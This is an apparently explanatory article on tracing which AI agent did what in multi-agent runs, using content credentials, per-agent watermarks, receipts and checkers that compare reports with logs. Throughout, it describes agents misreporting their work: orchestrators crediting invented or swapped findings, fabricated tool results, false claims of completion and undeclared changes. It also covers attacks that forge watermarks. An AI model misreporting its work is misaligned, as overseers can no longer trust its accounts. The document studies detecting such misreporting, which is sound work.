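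A platform can automatically label a file as AI-generated without keeping its credentials, so the researchers downloaded the posts and checked them again. The platforms had removed most of the original signals. OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still detect the remaining ones, which were probably the invisible watermarks. TikTok consistently added new Content Credentials for its own AI label, but these can't restore the history it removed. If the invented run's chart went through such a platform, a reader might learn that AI made it but not that the coder did.

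These tests cover images and videos on public platforms. They don't show how often a PDF keeps its manifest through email, a document system or a conversion to another format, which matters more for a business report.

Credentials can also be lost when an image passes from one AI system to another. In *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a user describes uploading an OpenAI image with valid credentials to ChatGPT. The copy available in the chat contained only the basic image data. This is one user's report, but a harness could easily cause the same problem by converting images before it passes them to a sub-agent. The harness should read and save the manifest before any conversion, or the next artifact's provenance record will be missing that part of its history.

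### Recovering a lost manifest

If the company keeps a copy of the manifest in a repository, someone with a stripped file can sometimes recover the manifest. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* describes how this works with images. Before publication, software adds an invisible watermark containing an identifier. A verification tool later reads the identifier from the stripped copy and uses it to look up the manifest. TrustMark, Adobe's open-source watermark for this purpose, can survive processing that removes metadata.

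A fingerprint is an alternative that adds nothing to the file. Software calculates it from the content and searches the repository for a close match. This approximate search can match a resized copy of the chart, but it might also return the manifest of a similar chart. If the coder had made two versions that differed in one bar, their fingerprints could be very close.

Neither a watermark nor a fingerprint shows that a copy is unchanged, so C2PA forbids using either as a hard binding. If a chart has been resized, its hash no longer matches the one in the recovered manifest. The reader learns where the original came from but has to compare the two images to see whether anyone altered the data. Recovery also works only if the manifest repository still exists. Text reports are harder to watermark than images, especially when each sub-agent's words need a different mark.

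### Authenticity of a file and accountability for actions

Even credentials that survive may not record the right information. Wee (2026) argues in *Trust by design* that tools for authenticating files grew out of concern about deepfakes and work well for finished digital objects. With agents, the problem is to establish what a system did and under whose authority. In one of Wee's examples, a workplace assistant reads an inbox, drafts a reply, schedules a meeting and updates a task list without anyone approving each step. A valid credential on the reply would not show whether the assistant had permission to schedule the meeting.

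Supporters of C2PA reply that ingredients carry part of this chain. In the invented run, ingredients could link the chart to the script and the script to the findings, and identify the software that produced each one. This is far more information than a statement that the final file is authentic, and readers can see it without access to the harness.

How much of a run Content Credentials can cover depends on which actions leave artifacts that end up in the result. The coder's script and the first researcher's findings do, but the second researcher's cancelled call, a database query that returned nothing useful, and an email that an agent sent along the way do not. An action in a manifest shows that a step took place, but not that anyone authorised it. Content Credentials are therefore a good way to send part of the record to outside readers, but they don't replace the trace and the signed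 log. If the manifest included the run ID, an auditor would know which log to ask for.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their outputs in a machine-readable format as AI-generated or manipulated. Providers can use metadata, watermarks or other signals, so the Act does not specifically require Content Credentials. Under Article 50(4), those who use AI to make deepfakes must visibly disclose that they used AI. The same applies to AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

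These duties began to apply on August 2, 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply.

A code of practice explains how companies can comply. Independent experts drew it up (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026), and the European Commission published the final version on June 10. The code is voluntary (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026), but the law firm Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

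Article 50 requires a mark showing that AI generated or manipulated the content, but the mark doesn't have to identify the system, the model or the agent. A voluntary code can't make identifying them a legal duty. A company could therefore mark the report from the invented run as AI-generated and leave out the fallback model and all the sub-agents without breaching Article 50.

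## Recovering authorship from the text alone

A paragraph copied out of a report usually comes without the file's Content Credentials or the harness's log. Even if the log exists, its owner may refuse to share it because it contains prompts and customer data. If several companies run the agents, each may hold only part of the record. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues treat such gaps as normal in these systems. When records are missing, the text may be the only evidence.

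### Guessing authorship from style

In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify which agent wrote each part of a text. They took conversations among four to six agents, joined the messages of each conversation into one text and removed the agents' names. They then told GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 how many agents there were and asked them to assign each block of up to 64 tokens to one agent.

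Both did little better than chance. With four agents, GPT-5 mini attributed 31 to 32 percent of tokens to the right agent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. With six agents, it attributed 19 to 21 percent correctly, compared with 17 percent for guessing.

The conditions were hard because every agent ran on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so their styles probably differed little, and the two guessing models had no samples of each agent's writing. A statistical method that compared the text with a prototype of each agent, and assumed that an agent usually keeps writing for a while, got 73 to 77 percent right. An auditor who knows what each agent's work looks like can therefore attribute most of the text correctly, though the resulting record is still inferred.

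### A secret key for each agent

A watermark is a signal deliberately added to the text, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on style. At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token. Watermarking software uses a secret key to raise some scores slightly and lower others. The result reads like ordinary text, but a program with the key can check whether the favoured tokens appear more often than they would by chance.

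Claude's text already carries a watermark of this general kind, which Anthropic says remains when someone copies the text. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users can't turn it off. For some older models, such as Opus 4.6, Anthropic warns that the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes sampling settings such as the temperature. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), the mark can also appear when Claude only proofreads or translates a person's writing. A mark that identifies Claude can't show which of two sub-agents running on Claude produced a text.

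Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), the method that Nian and colleagues propose, gives each agent its own key. The auditor holds a registry that lists each agent's key and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In simplified form, IET changes the score of each token v like this:

new score(v) = old score(v) + κ · kₐ[π(v)]

Here kₐ is a fixed pattern of positive and negative values for agent a, and κ sets the strength of the change (0.8 in the tests). The function π shuffles the vocabulary to assign each token a position in the pattern. The shuffle depends on the agent's key and the preceding text, so a word favoured in one place may be unfavoured in another.

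Suppose the first researcher's model scores "rose" and "grew" equally. If the pattern gives "rose" +1 and "grew" −1, the scores move 1.6 apart, and the chance of "rose" rises from 50 to 83 percent. The coder's key might favour "grew" at the same point. When the model is almost certain of the next token, as it often is in code or in the middle of a name, the change makes little difference, so the token carries little signal.

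### Finding where one agent stops and another starts

To read the signal, the auditor's program repeats the shuffle for every agent in the registry and looks up the value of each token yⱼ in that agent's pattern. It averages these values over a sliding window of w tokens:

f(t, a) = (1/w) Σ kₐ[π(yⱼ)], for j from t to t + w − 1

The agent that wrote the window should have a clearly positive average, while the others should be close to zero. The program then calculates the margin zₜ, which is the highest average minus the second highest.

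In this toy example, the first researcher wrote "Sales rose in spring" and the coder wrote "costs fell in autumn". Each word is one token, and the patterns contain only +1 and −1.

| | Sales | rose | in | spring | costs | fell | in | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's key | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Coder's key | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The coder's key gives "in" a different value each time because the preceding word is different. With a window of three words, the averages are:

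| Window | Researcher | Coder | Margin | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales rose in | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| rose in spring | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| in spring costs | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| spring costs fell | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.89 |
| costs fell in | −0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 | −0.11 |
| fell in autumn | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |

The margin falls to zero in the two windows that contain both agents' words. To locate the handover, the program adds up how far each margin is from the average margin, which is 0.56 here:

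Cₜ = Σ (zᵢ − average margin), for i from the start of the segment to t

This is the running sum in the last column. The program finds the point where the sum is furthest from zero and, if that distance passes a set threshold, starts a new segment there. In the example, that point is the fourth window, which begins with "spring". The program assigns "Sales rose in" to the researcher and the other five words to the coder. The boundary is one word too early, so one of the eight words is assigned to the wrong agent. On a longer text, the program repeats the search to find further boundaries.

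Three words are far too few in practice, because the average of three random values of +1 or −1 is typically 0.58 away from zero, while the average of 64 is only 0.13 away. IET uses a window of 64 tokens, roughly 50 English words, and accuracy in a chain of four agents peaked at that width. It was lower with 16 tokens, where chance matters more, and with 256, where a window can easily span several agents' text. A sub-agent that contributes a single sentence is therefore hard to detect.

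### Results with four to six agents

The main tests used 484 samples in each of nine settings. The agents worked in a star around one central agent, in a chain or in a branching tree. The table shows the share of tokens that each method credited to the right agent, as a range over the three layouts.

| Method | 4 agents | 5 agents | 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, guessing | 0.306–0.321 | 0.249–0.259 | 0.192–0.211 |
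| DeepSeek-V3.1, guessing | 0.279–0.297 | 0.244–0.263 | 0.198–0.219 |
| Comparison with prototypes | 0.748–0.755 | 0.742–0.762 | 0.729–0.766 |
| Unigram watermark | 0.833–0.842 | 0.764–0.783 | 0.744–0.761 |
| KGW watermark | 0.816–0.827 | 0.786–0.804 | 0.791–0.806 |
| IET | 0.863–0.867 | 0.832–0.851 | 0.818–0.830 |

Nian and colleagues adapted two older watermarks, Unigram and KGW, by giving each agent a separate key. IET beat the better of the two by 0.024 to 0.065 in each setting. The gain is modest, and a developer who already has one of the older watermarks could get much of the benefit by giving each agent its own key.

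IET recovered the order of agents' passages much more accurately than the two older watermarks. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, it scored at least 0.912, while neither of the others exceeded 0.617. This order may differ from the path messages took during the run. If the orchestrator in the invented run pasted the coder's text after the first researcher's, IET would show a step from researcher to coder, even if the two had never exchanged a message.

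Adding keys to the registry for eight agents that had written nothing, alongside the four active ones, only reduced accuracy from 0.863 to 0.860. Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders also made little difference. The watermark caused no significant loss on two sets of 100 maths problems, although sets that small are too small to reliably detect a drop of a few percentage points.

At an accuracy of 0.86, a method attributes about 140 tokens in a 1,000-token text to the wrong agent. That is good enough to identify which agent wrote most of a long passage, but settling a dispute over one sentence requires better evidence.

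### When the transcript has lost its names

In a second test, Nian and colleagues examined whether names recovered by IET help to find the agent that caused a failure. They took transcripts of failed runs in which people had already marked the agent at fault and replaced every agent's name with "Agent". They then had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct look for the agent at fault in three ways, with and without the recovered names.

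| How the model searched | Names intact | Names removed | Removed, then recovered with IET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 54.33% | 4.17% | 24.45% |
| One step at a time | 35.20% | 0% | 21.51% |
| Repeatedly halving the transcript | 44.13% | 0% | 21.98% |

Low scores are almost inevitable without names, because a model can hardly identify the right agent when the transcript gives them all the same label. The comparison with intact transcripts is more informative. Recovery restored only 45 to 61 percent of the original accuracy, and more than three-quarters of the answers were still wrong. It helped even less with finding the step where the run went wrong, with the best result rising from 10.28 to 14.71 percent.

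*Auditable Agents*, which shares authors with the IET paper, calls this kind of recovery "not a substitute for good logging". The results support this, and a log would have preserved every name with almost no overhead.

### What the developer must control

IET works only if every agent takes part. As Nian and colleagues describe it, the method credits each segment to the registered agent with the highest score and has no category for unknown authors. If Ana had added a paragraph to the report herself, IET would probably have credited it to one of the agents. In one test, replacing 10 percent of the segments with unmarked text lowered token accuracy by 5.6 percent.

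The developer must also be able to change the model's scores before it picks each token. That is simple with an open model on the developer's own machines, but a customer who receives only finished text from a provider can't do it. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, studied a workaround in which a second model adds the watermark by rewriting existing text. A harness could do this to each sub-agent's message, with a different key for each agent. The method worked well on open-ended text such as books, but most versions worked poorly on code, where a small change of wording can break the program. The method would therefore suit the first researcher's findings better than the coder's script.

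Sub-agents on different models cause another problem, because their tokenizers split text differently. Wang and Li (2026) report in *ByteMark* that the word "watermark" is one token for Qwen2.5, two for OpenLLaMA and three for TinyLlama. When they read the KGW watermark with the wrong tokenizer, detection fell from 99.6 percent to less than 2 percent, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of human text. IET's registry lists a tokenizer for each agent, but that entry can be wrong after a fallback to another model. In the invented run, model-B wrote the first researcher's findings. If the registry still listed model-A's tokenizer, the auditor might find no sign of the researcher.

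ByteMark avoids this by defining its signal on the bytes of the published text, which are the same whichever model wrote them. One detector found the mark in more than 99 percent of texts from several models. However, all the participating models share a key, so the mark doesn't show which of them wrote a passage. Giving each agent its own key seems possible, but Wang and Li did not test this.

Nian and colleagues left forgery out of scope. The auditor's registry contains the same keys the agents use, so anyone who obtains it can produce text in any agent's name, as with the shared key of an HMAC. A watermark is therefore useful when the parties trust the auditor and want to recover lost information, but much less useful when one party might want to frame another.

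### When the orchestrator rewrites everything

Nian and colleagues tested some changes made after the agents had finished writing. They gave the program the true boundaries between segments, which made the task easier. Translating the text into another language and back lowered token accuracy by 2.4 percent for French and 5.3 percent for Chinese. They acknowledge that heavier rewriting gradually weakens the signal.

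An orchestrator's report is harder to attribute than any of these, because the orchestrator generates every word again. If it has its own watermarking key, its watermark will run through the whole report. The sub-agents' watermarks would survive mainly in passages it copied, such as a quotation or an unedited appendix. In *Lost in Overlap*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that when a second watermarked model paraphrases a watermarked text, the two watermarks generally compete, and the stronger one makes the other harder to detect.

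At best, IET would correctly attribute the whole closing summary in the invented run to the orchestrator. It wouldn't show that the coder computed the figure credited to the first researcher. IET is more useful when a program joins the sub-agents' messages without rewriting them. The main tests use this type of text.

### Carrying the history through each rewrite

Chang and Echizen (2025), in *Chronology of Multi-Agent Interactions for Provenance of Evolving Information*, designed a scheme specifically for agents that overwrite one another's work. Each new text carries a record of all the agents so far, which they call a chronicle. In a chain of three agents, the chronicle grows like this, with 0 for a step that hasn't happened yet:

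```
researcher writes      [1, 0, 0]
coder rewrites         [1, 2, 0]
orchestrator rewrites  [1, 2, 3]
```

Every possible chronicle has a codeword that marks half of the model's vocabulary. While an agent writes, the software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the scores of the marked tokens. To recover the chronicle, a program counts how many of the text's tokens each codeword marks and picks the chronicle with the highest count. Before the next agent writes, the software reads the old chronicle and adds the new agent to it. It then embeds the longer chronicle in the new text, so none of the earlier wording has to survive.

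Chang and Echizen tested chains of three to six steps with two to four agents, all running on the same small Llama model. Each agent continued the previous agent's text and saw nothing else. With δ at 1, errors built up along the chain because a misread chronicle passes into every later text. With δ at 2 or 3, the software recovered the sequence of agents almost perfectly, but the wording was less natural.

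The strongest setting also withstood a good deal of editing. With two agents and six steps, accuracy stayed above 90 percent when random synonyms replaced up to 60 percent of the words. With four agents, accuracy fell below 90 percent at somewhere between 40 and 50 percent replacement. The test did not include paraphrasing by a model outside the scheme, which is more likely to happen to a business report.

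The program has to check every possible chronicle, and with n agents and T steps there are (n + 1)ᵀ of them. Four agents and six steps give 15,625, but ten agents and 20 steps would give more than 10²⁰. The developer also has to fix the maximum number of steps in advance. All the agents must share a vocabulary, which rules out many systems whose sub-agents run on different models.

A chronicle lists participants but doesn't link them to specific sentences. It would show that the coder took part even if the orchestrator had discarded all of the coder's work. The tests covered only chains, whereas an orchestrator that merges messages from two sub-agents would have two chronicles to combine. Chang and Echizen compare the chronicle to a signed chain of custody but report no forgery test, and any program with the codebook could embed a false history as easily as a true one.

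### Watermarks in an agent's choice of actions

An agent also makes choices that don't appear in its prose, such as which tool to call next. *AgentMark* (2026) points out that text watermarks don't establish where these planning decisions came from. A behavioural watermark uses a key to favour some of the available actions over others, and a verifier with the key checks a log of actions for the pattern. It is meant for logs that are missing their owner's name or whose origin is disputed, such as a record of searches held by another company's gateway. Because the check requires a log, it can't help someone who has only a paragraph of the report.

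Earlier versions, including the one in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026), tie the mark to each action's exact name, so renaming a tool breaks the mark. In *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026), Ji, Wan and colleagues instead group actions by meaning and mark the choice of group. They tested both approaches on five open models and pooled 20 runs for each decision. The table shows the share of marked logs each approach detected at a 1 percent false alarm rate.

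| Change to the log | Mark on exact names | Mark on groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 71–84% |
| Actions reworded | 5–17% | 49–66% |
| 30% of steps deleted | 81–93% | 45–59% |
| Both | 3–8% | 21–34% |

Grouping makes the mark much more resistant to rewording but weaker in an unchanged log. A company that expects others to copy its logs unedited would do better with exact names.

Ji and colleagues also tried to forge the mark. If the groups were public, an attacker who had seen one marked run could produce new actions that passed as the owner's every time. Making the grouping depend on a secret key cut the attacker's success rate to about 21 percent, and a finer secret grouping cut it to 1.2 percent in the best case. Copying was harder to stop. An attacker who chained together steps from the owner's earlier runs succeeded in 76 to 98 percent of attempts, close to the rate at which the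 detector recognised the owner's genuine runs.

*Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related attack, in which someone learns the watermark's biases from many old logs. The attacker in the study examined 200 logs, then edited 50 unmarked runs to look like the owner's. A forgery could pass either a check for one named owner or a stricter test that required identifying the owner among 256 possible identities.

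| What the key depends on | Passed as the named owner's | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Step number and recent actions | 17 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Preceding actions | 9 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Meaning of recent observations | 41 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| The same, with a new ID for each session | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The key favours different actions under each new session ID, so old logs are of little use to a forger. This protection disappears if sessions repeat. When the attacker had already seen logs from the same sessions, 44 forgeries passed the first check and 25 passed the second. Someone outside the scheme, such as the verifier or a marketplace, therefore has to issue the IDs and keep a record of them. IDs issued this way should also make it harder to chain old steps together, but neither study tested that.

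The scheme is fragile in other ways. Renaming the actions or removing the session ID made every log unrecognisable, even when the verifier pooled five runs. Without such changes, pooling worked in all 16 groups, but from single runs the verifier identified the owner in 42 of 50 household tasks and only 13 of 30 shopping tasks. *Is This Your Agent?* (2026) also describes it as an open question how reliably anyone can recover these marks as an agent's working context changes.

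Both studies identify an agent's owner, not one sub-agent among several. An owner could give each sub-agent a separate identity, but sub-agents often do too little to be identified this way. Rahaman and colleagues' stricter test requires at least eight distinct usable steps, while the first researcher in the invented run made only one search.

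## Checking a report against the record

If the harness's log has survived, a program can compare the finished report with it, so nobody has to guess from the text who wrote what. A stricter harness makes the orchestrator cite an artifact each time it assigns credit, and rejects citations that don't match the log. Under the strictest option, the harness writes the list of contributions itself, so the orchestrator never assigns credit.

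### Comparing each claim with the log

A checker could go through the closing summary of the invented run as follows:

1. Break the summary into claims, each with an agent, an action and an artifact, such as "coder, drew, chart".
2. Find the spans in the trace where that agent could have done the work.
3. Confirm that at least one of those steps finished and returned something.
4. Compare what it returned with the claim.
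5. If they don't match, search the other agents' outputs for the same content.
6. Label the claim correct, swapped, invented or unverifiable.
7. List any recorded contributions that the summary leaves out.

A claim that an agent did a piece of work is swapped if a different agent did it, and invented if the log is complete and nobody did it. The claim may be unverifiable if the log has gaps or someone has deleted the text of the outputs.

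| Claim | What the log shows | Label | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The coder drew the chart", and seven others like it | The credited agent finished the step, and its output matches | Correct | 8 |
| "The first researcher calculated the growth rate" | The first researcher finished, but only the coder's output contains the figure | Swapped | 1 |
| "The second researcher found…" | The harness cancelled the call, and no agent returned these findings | Invented | 3 |

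Even if a call was cancelled, the checker has to search the other outputs before labeling the findings as invented, because the first researcher might have produced them.

Two scores describe the result:

precision = correct claims / all claims = 8 / 12 = 67%

recall = contributions credited correctly / contributions in the record = 8 / 10 = 80%

The two contributions that don't count toward recall are the growth rate, which the summary credits to the wrong agent, and the one the summary omits. Both scores are necessary because a summary consisting of one correct claim would have perfect precision but only 10 percent recall.

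A person or a model has to divide the logged outputs into contributions to get the number ten, because the log records a handful of artifacts and one message from the first researcher may contain several findings. Dividing the outputs more finely changes recall even when the summary stays the same. Recall is therefore comparable only between runs whose outputs the team divided by the same rule.

### A matching figure can have the wrong source

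The comparison in step 4 is the hardest part. The simplest method is to search the saved outputs for the number in the claim. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tested this method on papers written by AI research agents. They labelled 256 numbers by hand and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. Searching for the value alone accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers.

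Their own checker also compares the words around the number. C is the set of words near the number in the paper, and E is the set of words that label a matching value in the result files, such as a column heading. The score is:

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

If C has four words, E has three and they share two, the score is 2 / (√5 × √4), or about 0.45. The checker then repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. It certifies the number only if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's. In one paper, the reported result 0.1000 matched 24 values in the files. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker correctly did not certify the result.

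People could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, but it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers. In a separate set of papers, people could also trace 19 of the 31 numbers that it left uncertified. Treating every uncertified number as false would have rejected more good numbers than bad ones, which is a strong reason to keep "unverifiable" separate from "invented".

A correct figure can also be missing from every sub-agent's output because the orchestrator calculated it from two others. *NumTrace* (2026), a method for auditing financial reports, records whether each number was copied or computed and, if it was computed, the formula and the source of each input. A tool that checks which agent produced each figure could use the same record to attribute the inputs to the sub-agents and the calculation to the orchestrator.

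### Using a model as the checker

A language model can recognise matches that a fixed rule misses, but it also accepts more wrong ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the human labellers. It accepted 95 percent of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. The rule and the model work better together. Of 129 numbers that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and people could trace 51 of those.

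Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, tested a checker on a wider range of claims, 2,356 in all. Their FaithDetector gives GPT-6 Astra a coding agent's report, the record of the work before it, and a list of common reporting errors. The model has to return each claim with a verdict and the evidence for that verdict. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked it only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

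| Method | False or unsupported claims found | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 59.7% | 78.8% |
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |

At these error rates, FaithDetector would find three or four of the four wrong claims in the invented run's summary. In about one in six such summaries, it would also wrongly flag at least one of the eight correct claims. It may do worse on claims about which sub-agent did what, which the test didn't measure separately. Of the 339 faulty claims Yang and colleagues used to develop their list of errors, only three gave the wrong source for a piece of information.

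One of FaithDetector's false alarms shows how a checker can be too strict. The disputed claim was that installing some packages had created a certain file. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded. The human labellers accepted this as enough evidence, but FaithDetector required a later step confirming that the file existed. A checker this strict could also reject the claim that the coder made the chart if the log recorded the script running but not the file it wrote.

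A program can do part of the model's checking. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) describes a test in which agents reviewed sets of files and their reports were checked for whether they disclosed any skipped files. A program used the transcripts, including those of sub-agents, to list the files that any agent had opened. The judge model saw only this list and the agent's written work, so it had to interpret the report but not the log. In the invented run, a program could likewise determine which calls finished, and the model would interpret what the summary claims.

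*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) makes a similar division. Its tool extracts a session's records by fixed rules, and a model then links claims to evidence. A reviewer can trace a claim back to the original records, knowing that the links are the model's interpretation. The paper demonstrates the tool on example sessions, and these don't show how often the links are wrong.

### Paraphrases and merged sentences

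Paraphrasing can cause the checker to miss a claim. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program looks only for numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, so it would skip "about an eighth". Comparing meanings instead of words isn't an easy fix. When the researchers replaced word overlap with a general-purpose measure of similar meaning, tuned to the same precision, the program certified 21 numbers instead of 57. The measure might do better on a researcher's prose than on the labels in result files, which often depend on exact terms such as "std" for standard deviation.

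A sentence in the report can also merge findings from different sub-agents. "Sales grew 12.4 percent after the company cut prices" might combine the coder's figure with the first researcher's finding about prices. A checker has to split the sentence and check each part separately, because it can't correctly credit the whole sentence to either agent. The suggestion that the price cut caused the growth may come from neither sub-agent, in which case the orchestrator added it.

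A claim may also come from an agent other than the credited source. *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026) describes an assistant that credited a claim about courage to a book by Damasio. The claim came from an AI-written note the assistant had retrieved, and the stored entry for the book contained no passage supporting it. The proposed record has separate fields for the supplier of the claim and the credited source. These fields would also help with nested sub-agents, where a researcher agent may pass on an assistant's finding under its own name.

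### Requiring an identifier for every claim

A harness can prevent some of these errors while the orchestrator is writing. It gives each artifact an ID and keeps a table of which agent made it. To credit an agent, the orchestrator has to submit the agent's name and an artifact ID. If the ID doesn't exist or the table lists a different agent, the harness returns an error and the orchestrator has to correct the claim.

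| Error in the summary | Would the ID check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Findings credited to the second researcher | Yes, because that researcher has no artifact to cite |
| The coder's figure credited to the first researcher, with the coder's ID | Yes, because the ID belongs to the coder |
| The same error, with the ID of the first researcher's message | No, someone has to read the message |
| "About a fifth" for the coder's 12.4 percent | No, someone has to compare the figures |
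| A contribution left out | Only if the summary never cites its artifact |

The check could also make an error harder to detect. After the harness rejects a finding credited to the second researcher, the orchestrator might keep the finding and change the name and ID to the first researcher's. The claim would then pass, even though nobody had done the work. If a claim changes after a rejection, its content therefore needs to be checked.

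*GlucoAgent* (2026) describes a single agent that writes programs to forecast people's blood sugar. After each successful program, the harness issues a reference containing a hash of the program, its output and details of the case. The agent must cite these references to support its forecast. Across 576 forecasts, the harness rejected 39 submissions, 38 of them for citing a reference it had never issued. It eventually accepted all the affected forecasts.

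Some of those 38 errors may have been copying mistakes, since each reference includes a 64-character hash. A short ID would be easier for a model to copy, and the harness could keep the hash in its own table. The check for unknown references catches invented ones, and the hash prevents someone from attaching a genuine reference to a different program or case. Neither shows that the cited output supports the agent's explanation.

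### Passing artifacts by reference

IDs are more useful if agents also pass work by reference, so that a message points to a file instead of repeating its contents. The orchestrator can then open the coder's original output when it needs the growth rate, and the coder remains the recorded author of that output.

Developers have adopted this approach mainly to save context and avoid confusion. *ReasModel* (2026), a system for mathematical modelling, does not forward each agent's full history because later agents could mistake passing ideas for final decisions. Instead, each agent leaves its files with an index of what the next agent should read. *MarkovSim* (2026), which runs computer simulations, passes work between agents only through files with a fixed layout. Garg has the orchestrator point sub-agents to a file of instructions instead of pasting in the text. These accounts suggest the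 approach is practical, but they don't establish how much it reduces misattribution.

The index in ReasModel is a declared record, because the agent that made the files also describes them. If that agent omits a file from the index, the next agent may never find it. A filename can also point to a newer version of a file than the sender meant. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026) tests a safeguard in which the receiver checks a reference's scope, version and hash against a trusted list before using the file.

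Even with references, the orchestrator has to open a file to write about it accurately, and opening every file would fill its context with the material that sub-agents were supposed to keep out. In MarkovSim, the agent that runs the simulation doesn't receive the original problem description, so each step of its plan has to repeat the details it needs from that description.

Very sparse messages can also increase token use. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) compared several ways for agents to communicate. Messages containing only the artifact led to more turns and used about three times as many tokens, because they left out the cues agents use to decide when to stop. This result may not carry over to messages that contain a reference instead of the artifact itself, but adding a short status such as "finished" would take very few tokens.

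Readers shouldn't have to deal with the IDs. A program can replace them with agents' names or numbered notes when it publishes the report. Leaving this to the orchestrator is risky because it may not replace them, as happened with the note codes in MS-Agent.

### Completion receipts

A completion receipt, issued when a call ends, records which agent or tool ran, whether it succeeded and what it returned. Some harnesses don't check a report of completion against such a record. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), DeepSeek's open-source harness describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and checks who is entitled to declare a goal complete, but not whether the work is done. *TraceGrant* (2026) accepts a task as complete only when every mandatory part has valid evidence, and a tool's report of success isn't enough by itself.

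For Claude Code, Yurukusa offers a free add-on called dispatch-receipt that requires a receipt for sub-agents' work. Another add-on stops the model from saying "done" until it has made a tool call to verify the claim. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* recommends both but gives no measurements of how well they work.

Basu (2026) evaluated receipts for ordinary tool calls in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. The harness signs each receipt with a key that the model can't access, and the model labels each of its claims with the receipt that supports it. A program then compares each claim with its receipt. The benchmark contains 1,200 responses with deliberately inserted errors and 600 without.

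| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The program wrongly flagged 4 percent of the clean responses and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91 percent, but the six types of error were equally common, so the overall rate should match the average of their six rates, which is only 87 percent. The method relies on the model to label its claims, which Claude did about 92 percent of the time and open models about 85 percent. None of the errors involved crediting the wrong agent, and there seems to be no published measurement of how well completion receipts assign credit among sub-agents.

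Receipts are also useful for work that didn't happen. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) proposes a record for actions that someone blocked or the agent abandoned, so that they stay in the evidence. It measures completeness as the share of expected stages that have a receipt. If the expected stages of the second researcher's call were sent, accepted and answered, and the harness had receipts for only the first two, the score would be 2/3. A separate receipt reading "cancelled, no output" would explain the gap.

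If a sub-agent delegates part of its task to a helper agent, the parent needs evidence about the helper's work too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that the parent check the sub-agent's own work, then check a signed statement from the helper to confirm that the sub-agent verified the helper's work. In longer chains, these checks are repeated at each level. A signed statement doesn't show that the output was right for the task, so the parent also has to compare the output with the assignment.

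### Letting the harness write the list

The harness can avoid most false credits by generating the list of contributions from its own log. For the invented run, it could add this to the report:

```
researcher-1   model-B     findings 7c1e   completed
researcher-2   no answer   no output       cancelled by harness
coder          model-C     script a41f     completed
coder          run_script  chart e09b      completed
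orchestrator   model-C     summary         completed
```

The list can credit the second researcher with findings only if the log is wrong. It can still repeat a logging error, such as a sub-agent that inherited its parent's name. It also gives less detail than a good summary. It shows that the coder wrote the script, but not which sentence of the report uses the growth rate. Tracing that sentence still requires artifact IDs beside the report's claims and someone to check the content.

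*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) illustrates why the orchestrator shouldn't keep this log. In this audit of coding agents' work, a line-by-line reading found undeclared changes that the orchestrator had recorded as "yes". At least three times, the orchestrator also took a new inventory of the files after changes had occurred outside any task, which made those changes part of the starting point for later comparisons. The harness should therefore take the inventories as well as write the list.

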